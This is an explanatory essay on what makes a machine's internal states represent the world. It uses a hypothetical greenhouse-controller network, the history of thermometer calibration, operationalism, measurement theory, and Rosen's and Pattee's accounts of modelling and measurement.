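# What grounds an AI system's internal representations in the world: measurement procedures and correspondence

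## What does it mean for a state inside a machine to represent something outside it?

In artificial intelligence, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Researchers use representations to explain much of behaviour. A rat finds its way back to food because cells in its hippocampus, a region of the brain, represent where it is. A self-driving car stops because a pattern of numbers in its software represents a stop sign. Whole sciences rest on such explanations, but there is no agreed account of why they are true. Something has to make the numbers in the car's software be about a stop sign rather than about something else, or nothing at all. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which proposes an answer, the philosopher Shea (2018) describes this as a small worry about the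 foundations that has not stopped research from continuing.

### A small network in a greenhouse

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Engineers usually set the weights by training the network, which means running an automatic procedure that adjusts them little by little until the outputs are good enough. The numbers the units hold at a given moment are their activations. An internal state is a pattern of activity inside a system, such as the list of activations in one layer of a network.

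A hypothetical network controls the vents of a greenhouse. Its only input is a thermometer reading in degrees Celsius, and two units sit between that input and the vents. After training, the first unit subtracts 20 from the reading, the second subtracts 28, and both replace negative results with zero. The vents open whenever the second unit's output is above zero.

At a reading of 24, the units hold 4 and 0, and the vents stay shut. At 34, they hold 14 and 6, and the vents open. At any reading of 20 or below, both hold 0, so the network's internal state is the same on a mild morning as in a hard frost. A large language model's internal states are the same kind of thing, but with thousands of such numbers in every layer.

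The thermometer is normally accurate to within 0.5 °C of the air temperature. One afternoon, the sun shines directly on it, and it reads 34 °C while the air is at 24 °C. The units hold 14 and 6, and the vents open even though the greenhouse doesn't need cooling.

Is the internal state wrong about the air, or right about the reading?

The owner of the greenhouse will say that the controller got the temperature wrong by ten degrees. A technician will find that the controller correctly processed the number it received, and will recommend a sunshade. Examining the two units more closely will not settle the matter, because they would hold the same values, 14 and 6, if the air really were at 34.

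### Content and misrepresentation

The owner and the technician disagree about the state's content, which is what the state represents and so what would have to be true for it to be correct. If the content of "14 and 6" is that the air is at 34 °C, the state is false this afternoon, but if the content is that the thermometer reads 34, the state is true and the fault is somewhere else. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the situation in which it occurs.

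The state's content might instead be an instruction to open the vents. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that most theorists recognise imperative contents of this kind alongside informative ones, and that some states have both. An instruction cannot be false, but it can be one the system should not follow, as this one is on the sunny afternoon.

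Misrepresentation matters because it helps explain behaviour. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is will miss his train. As Shea points out, his mistake explains both why he missed it and why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes late. Misrepresentation is also strange, because whether a state is correct depends on facts outside the system, and those facts may make no difference to what happens inside it. If the rat's hippocampal cells misrepresent its position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction, even though the same firing would have passed through the same circuits if the position had been right.

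Many philosophers also hold that a state must be capable of being wrong to count as representing something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Some recent work on neural networks adopts this view. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that judges whether two shapes are the same and that closely but imperfectly matches a simple circuit. Where the match fails, the network can enter its "same" state when the shapes differ. It is natural to say that the network then misrepresents the shapes and that this helps explain its wrong answer.

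*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the condition. A mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a narrow task, so accuracy and error alone do not explain success and failure. A test for whether something is a representation therefore need not mention them. Both works accept that representations can be wrong, and they disagree only about whether the test should include this.

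### Carrying information

Correlation alone doesn't seem to be enough for a state to represent something. A state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning one changes the odds of the other. The number of rings in a tree stump carries information about how long the tree lived, but nothing in the tree reads the rings, so, as Martínez puts it, they represent nothing to the tree. Similarly, heart rate carries information about excitement, but few people would say that the heart represents excitement.

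Information alone also isn't enough to determine what a state represents, because a state carries information about too many things. The greenhouse state carries information about the air temperature, the thermometer reading, the brightness of the sun and the time of day. Choosing the strongest of these links doesn't help, because it would select the reading rather than the air temperature. Above 20 °C, the state follows the reading exactly but the air temperature only to within half a degree. Shea makes the same observation about brains, where a neural state usually correlates best with other neural states nearby, although scientists want to say that it represents a distant object.

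Information also leaves no room for mistakes. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "indicates" for a strict version of the idea, in which a state indicates a fact only if the fact obtains and the state guarantees it under normal background conditions. A state therefore cannot indicate something false. On the sunny afternoon, the greenhouse state indicates nothing about the air, rather than falsely indicating that it is at 34 °C. In looser versions, a state means whatever tends to cause it. Sunlit thermometers are among those causes, so every error counts as a truth. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

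### How three fields use the word

People who study representations disagree about what a state needs besides information to count as one, partly because they use the concept for different purposes. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) surveyed the concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They come from all three fields and report that they do not share a single definition. They identify four demands that researchers place on an internal state. Researchers may require that the state carry information, that the information be useful for the system's goals, that it be in a format other parts of the system could use, and that the system actually use it. A state can easily meet some of these demands without meeting others. For example, detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls is not useful to a rat until it starts looking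 for a place to climb out.

Engineers often require only that a representation carry information about what it represents. By that standard, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and every layer of a neural network represents the network's input. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the engineer's notion in similar terms, as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They defend this notion for engineering, where it is useful to report that the early layers of an image classifier work as edge detectors, and doing so requires no theory of content. They object to moving from such reports to grand claims that models represent the structure of reality.

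The engineer's permissive usage leaves the content of a representation vague. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture, so on this usage it represents all three at once.

Neuroscientists often also require that the information be in a format that is easy to extract. The signals leaving the eye contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing. In the inferotemporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, a simple weighted sum of activity is enough to recover some facts about what kind of thing the object is. This is a large part of why neuroscientists say that the inferotemporal cortex, and usually not the eye, represents those facts.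 Such a test shows that the rest of the brain could use the information, but not that it does.

Philosophers tend to hold, as do some neuroscientists, that a state represents something only if the system uses it, meaning that the state affects what the system does. Some accounts also require that the state be there because a history of selection favored that effect. For example, neuroscientists accept that one region of a monkey's visual cortex represents the direction of motion largely because interfering with the region changes the monkey's judgments about which way a field of dots is moving.

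Even when a system uses a state, it can be unclear what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but they still argue over whether its content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object". The greenhouse vents pose the same difficulty, because the owner and the technician can agree that the controller uses its state and still disagree about what that state represents.

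There is little evidence about how deep these differences between fields go. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of brain recordings and asked how far they agreed that the activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, responded to it, and so on. The answers varied little by discipline. Respondents seemed unsure which brain activity counts as representing anything, and they preferred plain causal words such as "responding".

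Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should perhaps reform the concept of representation or drop it. Richmond (2023) argued in a commentary that this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Favela and Machery's study also excluded computer scientists during recruitment, so it cannot show whether engineers view the concept differently from the study's participants.

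Baker and colleagues ran an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024. Visitors to their poster placed stickers on a grid to mark how they think about representations and how they use the term in print. Some think in terms of use but publish in terms of format, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll is small and therefore weak evidence, but it fits Favela and Machery's result if the fields differ more in what their methods allow people to claim than in what people mean by the word.

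### What makes it so, and how anyone finds out

Shea distinguishes what makes it the case that a state has its content from how anyone can tell what that content is. The first is the state's grounding. Similarly, a coin is genuine because a mint struck it, but a shopkeeper checks it by weighing it, and a good enough forgery passes. A method can likewise be excellent evidence of a state's content without being any part of its grounding.

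Researchers have two main tools for gathering evidence about what a neural network's internal states represent. A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the world from another model's internal states. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as researchers would expect if the state represents what they think it does.

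Suppose an engineer tries both probing and intervention in the greenhouse. On ordinary days above 20 °C, a probe that adds 20 to the "subtract 20" unit's activation gives the air temperature to within half a degree and the reading exactly. She then intervenes on a cool morning by setting the units to 14 and 6. The vents open, as expected whether the units' content concerns the air, the reading or the vents. Both tools work perfectly, but their results don't settle the disagreement between the owner and the technician.

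"Measurement" also refers to two different activities here. The system measures the air with the thermometer, and the engineer measures the system by recording the activations of the two units. Either measurement can fail while the other succeeds. On the sunny afternoon, the thermometer is off by ten degrees, but the engineer's record may be flawless. On another day, the thermometer is accurate, but she records the wrong unit. A better record of the units also does nothing to connect them to the air.

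The distinction is easy to overlook because researchers can use a system's states in ways the system has no part in. Baker and colleagues mention brain scans, in which researchers track blood oxygen levels as a sign of neural activity without assuming that the oxygen represents something to the brain. They also imagine a login system that treats a person's brainwaves as a signature and ignores whatever they originally represented.

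### Three views of grounding

The correspondence view holds that internal states represent the environment because relations among the states match relations among things in the environment, much as distances on a map match distances on the ground. An assignment of states to things that makes these relations match is called a relation-preserving map.

Three greenhouse states can illustrate a map that preserves a relation. The map assigns the state "2 and 0" to air at 22 °C, "6 and 0" to air at 26 °C, and "14 and 6" to air at 34 °C. One state has a larger number in the "subtract 20" unit than another if and only if the air assigned to it is hotter. Swapping the assignments of 22 and 26 would break the match, because a larger number would then go with cooler air. In Shea's notation, V is a relation between internal states, H is a relation between things in the world, and *f* is the map. The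 map preserves the relation when, for every pair of states *a* and *b*, V(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if H(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

The function view, which philosophers call teleosemantics, holds that a state represents what selection, training or design shaped it to track or to guide action in relation to. Just as a heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, a state can have the function of tracking something even when it fails to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions also include correspondence or information, so the views do not always conflict.

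On the measurement view, internal states represent the environment only through procedures that make them depend on measurements of it. In the greenhouse, those procedures include calibrating the thermometer, measuring the temperature with it and sending the reading to the network. Without them, "14 and 6" is just a pair of numbers. A model that learns only from text has no sensors of its own, so the view faces what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols could get their meaning from anything but more symbols.

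## How does an instrument's reading come to stand for a quantity?

The greenhouse's owner and its technician disagree about what the controller represents, but both assume that a thermometer measures temperature. Early users of thermometers had no good reason to assume this. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workshop marked its thermometers by its own private standard. Two thermometers from different workshops could both read 40 at different temperatures.

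Makers solved part of this problem with fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water. They marked the height of the liquid at both points, called the marks 0 and 100, and divided the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. Every thermometer built this way agrees with every other at two temperatures. In between, the reading depends on the liquid:

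| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Air thermometers, which rely on the expansion of a gas, roughly agreed with mercury thermometers between the fixed points but diverged from them well above 100 °C. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 and an alcohol thermometer reads 44, which is right?

Mercury is right if it expands evenly with temperature. To show that it does, someone would have to warm it in equal steps of temperature and check that the column rises equally each time. Knowing that the steps are equal takes a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang made this circle the centre of his book on the history of thermometry, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, breaks it into four steps:

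1. An investigator wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a mercury column.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, written X = *f*(Y).
4. To test whether *f* has the right form, she would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which she cannot yet measure.

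Philosophers call this the coordination problem. It arises whenever someone has to justify that a procedure measures a quantity that can only be accessed through procedures of that kind. The problem applies even to the fixed points used to calibrate thermometers. According to the NYU notes on Chang's opening chapter, thermometer makers had to be sure that water always boils at the same temperature before they had a thermometer good enough to check this.

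### Trying to get out of the circle

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures without a thermometer. Mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two. De Luc's scale had 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, so halfway was 40. At that point his mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc wrote, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!"

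But the mixture is at the halfway point only if water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton denied this in 1808. Like most of his contemporaries, he thought heat was a fluid, called caloric. He argued that water shrinks when mixed, so it has less capacity for caloric and must end up hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had already used a rival caloric theory to argue that the mixture must be cooler. Settling the matter would have required measuring how much heat water takes per degree, which itself required a way to measure degrees.

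Gases looked more promising, because Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had both reported in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount. Their result left open whether gases expand evenly, by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a theoretical argument that they do. He took the pressure P of a gas to be proportional to ρ²*c*², where ρ is its density and *c* the free caloric in each molecule, and the temperature T to be proportional to ρ*c*². Dividing one by the other makes P proportional to ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of the gas is proportional to its temperature. Physicists still use that law for dilute gases, although they gave up caloric long ago. But in 1821 the argument could persuade only people who already believed in unobservable particles of caloric and in Laplace's guesses about them.

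Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, stopped trying to prove which thermometer was true. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this "comparability", and testing it only requires comparing the thermometers' readings with each other.

Mercury thermometers disagreed with one another because the glass tube expands too, and different glasses expand differently. When Regnault's air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C, although the two had agreed at 0 and 100 °C. Air thermometers agreed much better. Regnault filled two with air at quite different densities, and up to about 340 °C they never differed by more than 0.3 °C. But not every gas could replace air. By about 320 °C, a thermometer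 filled with another gas read almost 3 °C lower than the air thermometer.

Regnault's air thermometer had thin connecting tubes, and he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air inside them, even though his experiments would soon discredit such thermometers. Chang defends this, arguing that the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered, that mercury thermometers work reasonably well at moderate temperatures, and that the test was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had arrived at them.

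The test also presupposes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Without this principle, two thermometers in the same bath could read 354 and 360.5 and both be right. Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can prove it. Regnault was also lucky, because several types of thermometer might have passed his test while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), he showed that air thermometers behave more consistently than their rivals, but not that they are correct.

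### Answers by definition

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, faced the coordination problem in his laboratory. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. His answer to the problem, published in 1927 and later known as operationalism, was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations." On this view, length is whatever one gets by laying rods end to end. Timing a light pulse is a different operation, so, strictly, it measures a different quantity.

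Operationalism removes the circularity for thermometers by treating mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature as two concepts, each measured by its own instrument. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both where the results agree within experimental error, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

In the same year, the philosopher of physics Hans Reichenbach held that scientists connect a theory's terms to the world by stipulation. For example, they stipulate that a measuring rod keeps its length when someone carries it elsewhere. No experiment could refute this, because a force that stretched everything equally would also stretch whatever the experimenter used to check. Reichenbach concluded that the statement is a rule for applying the word "length", and so is neither true nor false. He called such rules coordinative definitions. Ernst Mach had taken the same position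 on thermometers in 1896, arguing that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard fluid.

Unlike Bridgman, Reichenbach allowed a concept to get the rest of its meaning from theory. *Coordination and Measurement* argues that in Reichenbach's early work, some coordinating principles are more basic than conventions, because nobody could identify a magnitude to measure without them. The principle of single value may be one of them.

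Regnault's years of work would be hard to understand if the choice of standard were only a convention, because he could have simply picked a fluid. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) criticizes conventionalists in general for treating the adoption of a standard as a matter of convenience and overlooking the experiments that constrain it. They also make every change of standard look like an arbitrary jump. But the people who designed Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale behind the world's clocks, took great pains to keep it compatible with the older astronomical scales while reducing the uncertainty.

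### Answers from history

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious. Scientists cannot answer "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring temperature?" separately, so they answer them together, adjusting theory and instruments until they fit. We can use today's physics to explain why air thermometers worked, but someone in Regnault's position could already give good reasons for preferring them, given what people then accepted. Coordination looks unjustified only if we insist on a starting point with no presuppositions, which nobody ever has.

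In Chang's account of this adjustment, people begin with a crude ordering of things from cold to hot, largely by feel. They build thermoscopes, which show which of two things is hotter without giving a number, and trust them because they mostly agree with what people feel. Once people trust the thermoscope, they accept its reading over touch when the two disagree. Numbered thermometers then refine the thermoscope's ordering, and better thermometers correct the earlier ones. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In each round, people rely on the existing standard while correcting it, so they don't need a perfect one to start. Regnault's use of mercury thermometers inside an air thermometer is a small example.

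The method also extends a scale to conditions where the old instruments don't work. A mercury thermometer, for example, is little use for measuring mercury's freezing point. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured it with a thermocouple, in which heat at the junction of two metals drives an electric current, after checking the thermocouple against an air thermometer. He got −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. None of these methods had been independently verified, but they agreed with one another, and Chang calls the result a "consistent ring" of methods, according to the NYU notes.

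Such a ring of instruments could be consistently wrong if all its members shared a bias. But gas, alcohol and electrical thermometers work by different physical processes, and it would be odd for the same error to turn up in all of them. Realists about measurement, who hold that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them, take the agreement as evidence that the instruments are responding to the same fact. This is a good argument, though it gives no reason to think that any particular instrument is exactly right. Van Fraassen's account of coordination doesn't depend on the realists' argument.

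### Many procedures, and procedures that err

Most philosophers now reject operationalism, for two main reasons. First, scientists measure a single quantity in many ways. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that if each way had its own concept, science would end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature and lose the simple, unified laws it aims at. Second, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether it measures what it should.

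In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Chang gives Bridgman the best defence he can. He replies to the charge of multiplying concepts that the critics assume what they need to show. Two operations may measure the same aspect of reality, but that has to be demonstrated, and the minimum evidence is that their results agree where their ranges overlap. Einstein had shown that physicists skipped this check when they assumed that "at the same time" meant the same for distant events as for nearby ones, though nobody had specified how to judge it at a distance.

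Agreement between readings is only a minimum requirement for saying that two instruments measure the same quantity. *Operationism again*, a commentary on Bridgman's place in psychology, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Nobody concludes that they measure the same thing. Agreement between two operations is meaningful only if some concept connects them.

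According to Michigan Tech lecture notes on his work, Hempel held that theory, rather than the measurements themselves, connects a reading to a quantity, and that theory can also show that an accepted procedure was only approximately right. Chang thinks that ordinary practical operations can sometimes make the connection. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and defined a scale on which temperature above red heat was proportional to the shrinkage. This met Bridgman's requirement that a concept be defined by the operations used to measure it. But when Wedgwood later used the expansion of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 °F for his air furnace, which is far too high.

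The chemist John Frederic Daniell rejected Wedgwood's converted temperatures. On Wedgwood's figures, silver melted at about four and a half times the temperature of a red heat visible in daylight. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red, and that the extra fuel this takes is far too little to account for such a rise. Daniell made this argument without a better thermometer, relying on fires, crucibles and the rough knowledge that a steady fire warms things steadily.

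That is a convincing reply to the charge that operations can never err, but it undermines operationalism, because Daniell could fault Wedgwood's procedure only if "temperature" already meant more than any one procedure for measuring it. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his claim that concepts are synonymous with operations was, out of context, "obviously going too far". Operationalism fails as a theory of what a reading stands for, but it still offers good advice, which is that people who extend a concept to new conditions should say what they would do to apply it there.

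### From the reading to the result

Since the early 2000s, Eran Tal and several other philosophers have developed model-based accounts of measurement, drawing on metrology, the science of measuring instruments and standards. Tal's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Measurement in Science*, explains the central distinction between indications and outcomes. An indication is a state of the instrument at the end of the measurement process, such as the digits "20" on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, with a unit and an uncertainty, such as that a stone's mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%.

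Getting from an indication to a measurement outcome requires a model of the measuring process, a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings affect the indication. For example, a surveyor who measures a wall with a metal rod on a hot day has to correct for the rod's expansion. If she leaves heat out of her model, she reads the same marks but reports a different length. Similarly, a thermometer in the sun can give the wrong air temperature because the usual model doesn't include direct heating by the sun. One indication can therefore support several outcomes, depending on what the model includes.

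Both objections to operationalism can be answered without defining temperature by a single instrument. Two procedures measure the same quantity if their outcomes, each corrected using that procedure's own model, agree within their uncertainties and fit the background theory. A procedure gives a wrong result when its model omits or misdescribes something that affects the instrument's reading.

Accuracy is harder to assess because it is naturally defined as closeness to the true value, and no one can look up the true value of a continuous quantity. Metrologists therefore often assess it by how closely the values they could reasonably attribute to the object agree with one another, given the evidence and what they know about the instruments. This makes accuracy possible to estimate, but if the instruments share a bias, the reasonable values can cluster tightly around the wrong value. Using independent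 instruments reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

Some philosophers deny that every measured quantity has a true value. Paul Teller gives the example of the velocity of sound in air. Speaking of a single velocity assumes air of uniform composition, temperature and pressure, and no actual air is like that. He regards a true value as a useful idealisation that lets scientists check whether their measurement outcomes are consistent. He may be right about differences in the fifth decimal place, but the disagreement between Daniell and Wedgwood seems to have been about more than consistency.

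### Numbers that mirror relations

The representational theory of measurement, which Patrick Suppes and his colleagues developed from the 1950s, addresses why numbers can describe heat or length. It begins with things and the relations between them that people can establish without numbers, such as that one rod is at least as long as another, or that two rods laid end to end make a longer one. To measure is to construct a map φ from the things to numbers that preserves these relations. For rods, φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*) if and only if *a* is at least as long as *b*, and the number for two rods laid end to end is φ(*a*) + φ(*b*).

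The theory's mathematics consists largely of two kinds of theorem. A representation theorem shows that at least one such map exists if the relations among the things satisfy certain axioms. A typical axiom is that if *a* is at least as long as *b* and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*. A uniqueness theorem identifies the transformations that turn one acceptable map into another, which shows how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers.

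For everyday temperature scales the relevant relation is among gaps. Where *a* is hotter than *b* and *c* is hotter than *d*, the gap between *a* and *b* is at least as large as the gap between *c* and *d* if and only if

φ(*a*) − φ(*b*) ≥ φ(*c*) − φ(*d*).

Given suitable axioms, any acceptable map other than φ has the form αφ + β, where α is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, with α = 9/5 and β = 32. Water at 10, 20 and 40 °C is at 50, 68 and 104 °F. On both scales, the second temperature difference is twice the first (20 and 10 degrees in Celsius, 36 and 18 in Fahrenheit). Ratios of the temperatures themselves are not preserved, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Calling water at 20 °C "twice as hot" as water at 10 °C therefore describes the Celsius scale rather than the water.

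Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ more seriously, because they disagree about which temperature gaps are equal. A bath that reads 50 on the mercury thermometer is exactly halfway between ice water at 0 and boiling water at 100. The alcohol thermometer reads 44 in the same bath, so the lower gap is 44 degrees and the upper one 56. No choice of α and β converts one scale into the other, because both already agree at 0 and 100, which forces α = 1 and β = 0. A theorist can use the expansion of either fluid to define equal gaps, satisfy the axioms, and prove that a scale exists, so choosing between the fluids takes experiments like Regnault's.

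Advocates of model-based accounts also object that early versions of the representational theory required the relations among objects to be observable before anyone measured them. Nobody could observe equal gaps in temperature before there were thermometers. Tal adds that the theory neglects calibration, error and uncertainty. Rizza (2025) objects that recent assessments, including a later one by Tal, separate the mathematics from the scientific work that motivated it. Even if that is true, the mathematics needs the scientific work to supply the relations it describes.

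The correspondence view relies on the same kind of map, but from internal states to things. Measurement therefore already involves a correspondence, and anyone who holds the measurement view relies on a match between the structure of the readings and the structure of the quantity.

Mari (1997), in *The role of determination and assignment in measurement*, argues that measurement needs more than a relation-preserving map. It also needs a measuring system, a physical arrangement that compares the thing with an external standard in a way that doesn't depend on who is measuring. Mari imagines a football coach who gives each player a number according to his position, then checks a player during a game by reading the number on his shirt. The two acts are formally identical, since each pairs a player with a number. But the coach finds something out only when he reads the shirt, because the number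 he gets then depends on the player in front of him.

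## Is measurement the only link between a machine's internal states and the world?

In Mari's example, a football coach learns something about the player in front of him only when he reads the player's shirt. The strictest form of the measurement view extends this to every internal state of every machine, and holds that measurement is the only link between the state and the machine's surroundings.

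The idea comes from physics. In *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894), Heinrich Hertz asked what it takes for a theory to picture the world. He required that what follows from our picture of a thing match the picture we later form of what actually happens to it. For example, an astronomer's picture of a planet implies where the planet should be next month. That position should match the one in the new picture she forms when she looks again next month.

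Hertz asked only that theories agree with experience, not that they resemble the world in any further way. *Mechanistic Images in Geometric Form* (2005), a study of his book, describes him as treating theories as images of the world and not as the true design behind it. Pattee (2015), in *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness*, quotes Hertz's reason that, apart from this agreement, "we do not know, nor have we any means of knowing" whether our conceptions conform to things.

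Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, breaks Hertz's requirement into operations. An observer measures something and uses the result to set the starting values of a formal model. She then computes what a second measurement should show, makes that measurement, and compares the result with the prediction. The world affects the procedure only through a measuring device, once at each measurement.

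### Rosen's loop in the greenhouse

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based a theory of living things on a similar procedure. In *Anticipatory Systems*, Rosen (2012) argues that organisms contain predictive models of themselves and their environment, and use the predictions to control their present behaviour. He called the link between a model and its subject the "modelling relation" and drew it as a loop of arrows between a natural system and a formal one.

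The greenhouse controller makes no predictions, so suppose that an engineer adds a forecasting step. Her records show that the air warms by 3 °C in half an hour when the sun is out and the vents are shut. She holds the vents shut and starts when the air is at 24 °C:

1. **Encode.** The thermometer reads 24, and the "subtract 20" unit holds 4.
2. **Infer.** The network adds 3 and gets 7.
3. **Decode.** The engineer adds 20 and gets a forecast of 27 °C.
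4. **Compare.** Half an hour later, she measures the air and checks the forecast against the result.

Meanwhile, the air has gone from 24 to 27 °C simply by warming up. As Heather and Rossiter, in *Information Systems and the Theory of Categories*, explain, the formal system is a satisfactory model when the route through encoding, inference and decoding ends where the natural system's own causes end. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. Let *x* be the air temperature now and *h*(*x*) the temperature half an hour later. If *e* is the encoding, *g* the inference and *d* the decoding, the diagram commutes when

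*d*(*g*(*e*(*x*))) = *h*(*x*).

At 24 °C, both sides come to 27 °C. At 5 °C, the same warming would take the air to 8 °C. But the network's unit holds 0 at every temperature up to 20 °C, so the network gets 3, which the engineer decodes as 23 °C. The error comes from the encoding, which doesn't distinguish 5 °C from 20 °C, rather than from the inference.

In practice, a model and the real system rarely match exactly. According to *When Will a Modeling Relation Commute?*, Rosen described a model as a surrogate in his last unpublished work, which suggests that the match is good enough when the model can stand in for the system.

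The sunny afternoon is more troubling. The air is at 24 °C, but the thermometer reads 34 °C, so the unit holds 14 and the forecast is 37 °C. Half an hour later the air is at 27 °C. If the sun is still on the thermometer, it reads 37 °C and the forecast appears correct. The comparison is also a measurement, and it has the same fault as the encoding. A second thermometer in the shade would reveal the error.

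*The modeling relation*, Donald Mikulecky's account of Rosen's scheme, adds that encoding and decoding belong to neither system, and that nobody can derive them from within the formal one. For example, nothing in the rule "add 3" shows that 4 stands for 24 °C, since the same sum could forecast a bank balance.

### Why a simulated thermometer measures nothing

The physicist Howard Pattee, who describes his close work with Rosen in *Laws, Constraints, and the Modeling Relation* (2007), argued that a formal model connects to the world only through measurements that set the values of its symbols. *The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee, 2001) begins with Newton's laws, which allow a planet endlessly many orbits. The laws have no observable consequences until someone measures the planet's position and velocity, which determines its orbit. The laws also don't determine what to measure or when.

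Including the measuring device in the model doesn't remove this dependence, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed. Suppose a device M measures a system S. M is a physical object too, so the same laws can describe S and M together. But this larger description needs its own starting values, and getting them requires another device, M′. Adding M′ to the description creates a need for yet another device, and so on without end.

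In the greenhouse, S is the air and M is the thermometer. Suppose the engineer simulates both on her computer, down to the expansion of the mercury. If she enters 24 °C as the starting temperature, the simulated thermometer will settle at 24, even if the real air is at 10. A more detailed simulation would do the same. The web entry *simulation* quotes a 1988 paper in which Pattee describes simulation as a mapping from observable aspects of a system to symbols. He contrasts it with a realisation, which replaces something by performing its function. A simulated thermometer cannot perform a thermometer's function because its reading doesn't depend on the real air.

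The regress stops only when someone draws a line between the record of a measurement and the event it records. Pattee calls this line the epistemic cut. The thermometer obeys the same physics as the air, so he doesn't mean that the line separates two kinds of stuff. He also accepts von Neumann's view that its placement is largely arbitrary. The owner of the greenhouse can therefore draw it between the air and the thermometer, and take the network's state as a record of the air. The technician can draw it between the thermometer and the network, and take the same state as a record of the reading. Von Neumann's argument shows that there must be a line somewhere, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

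Von Neumann's argument also does not by itself establish the measurement view. He was asking what it takes to compare a theory with experiment, whereas Pattee holds that nothing can be "about" anything without such a cut, even in a single cell. The regress shows that nobody can test a model without measuring something. The measurement view needs a further argument to show that an untested model cannot be about anything.

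### Cariani's division of labour

Peter Cariani, a hearing researcher who drew on both Pattee and Rosen, made much of that argument by separating the jobs that a device's parts can do. His dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), identifies these as measurement, computation and control. His later work adds evaluation, which compares results with goals.

| Operation | What it connects | In the greenhouse |
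|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The surroundings to an internal state | The thermometer reading sets the two units |
| Computation | One internal state to another | The first unit subtracts 20 |
| Control | An internal state to the surroundings | The vents open |
| Evaluation | Results to goals | Training adjusts the weights when the vents open at the wrong time |

Measurement gives states their meaning, computation gives them their formal relations to one another, and evaluation ties them to a purpose. Cariani holds that none of the three can replace another. He also argues that an observer can tell measurement from computation by watching the device, because a measurement can have more than one outcome, whereas a computation reliably gives the same output for the same input. The thermometer might have read 22 or 26, but once it reads 24, the units have to hold 4 and 0.

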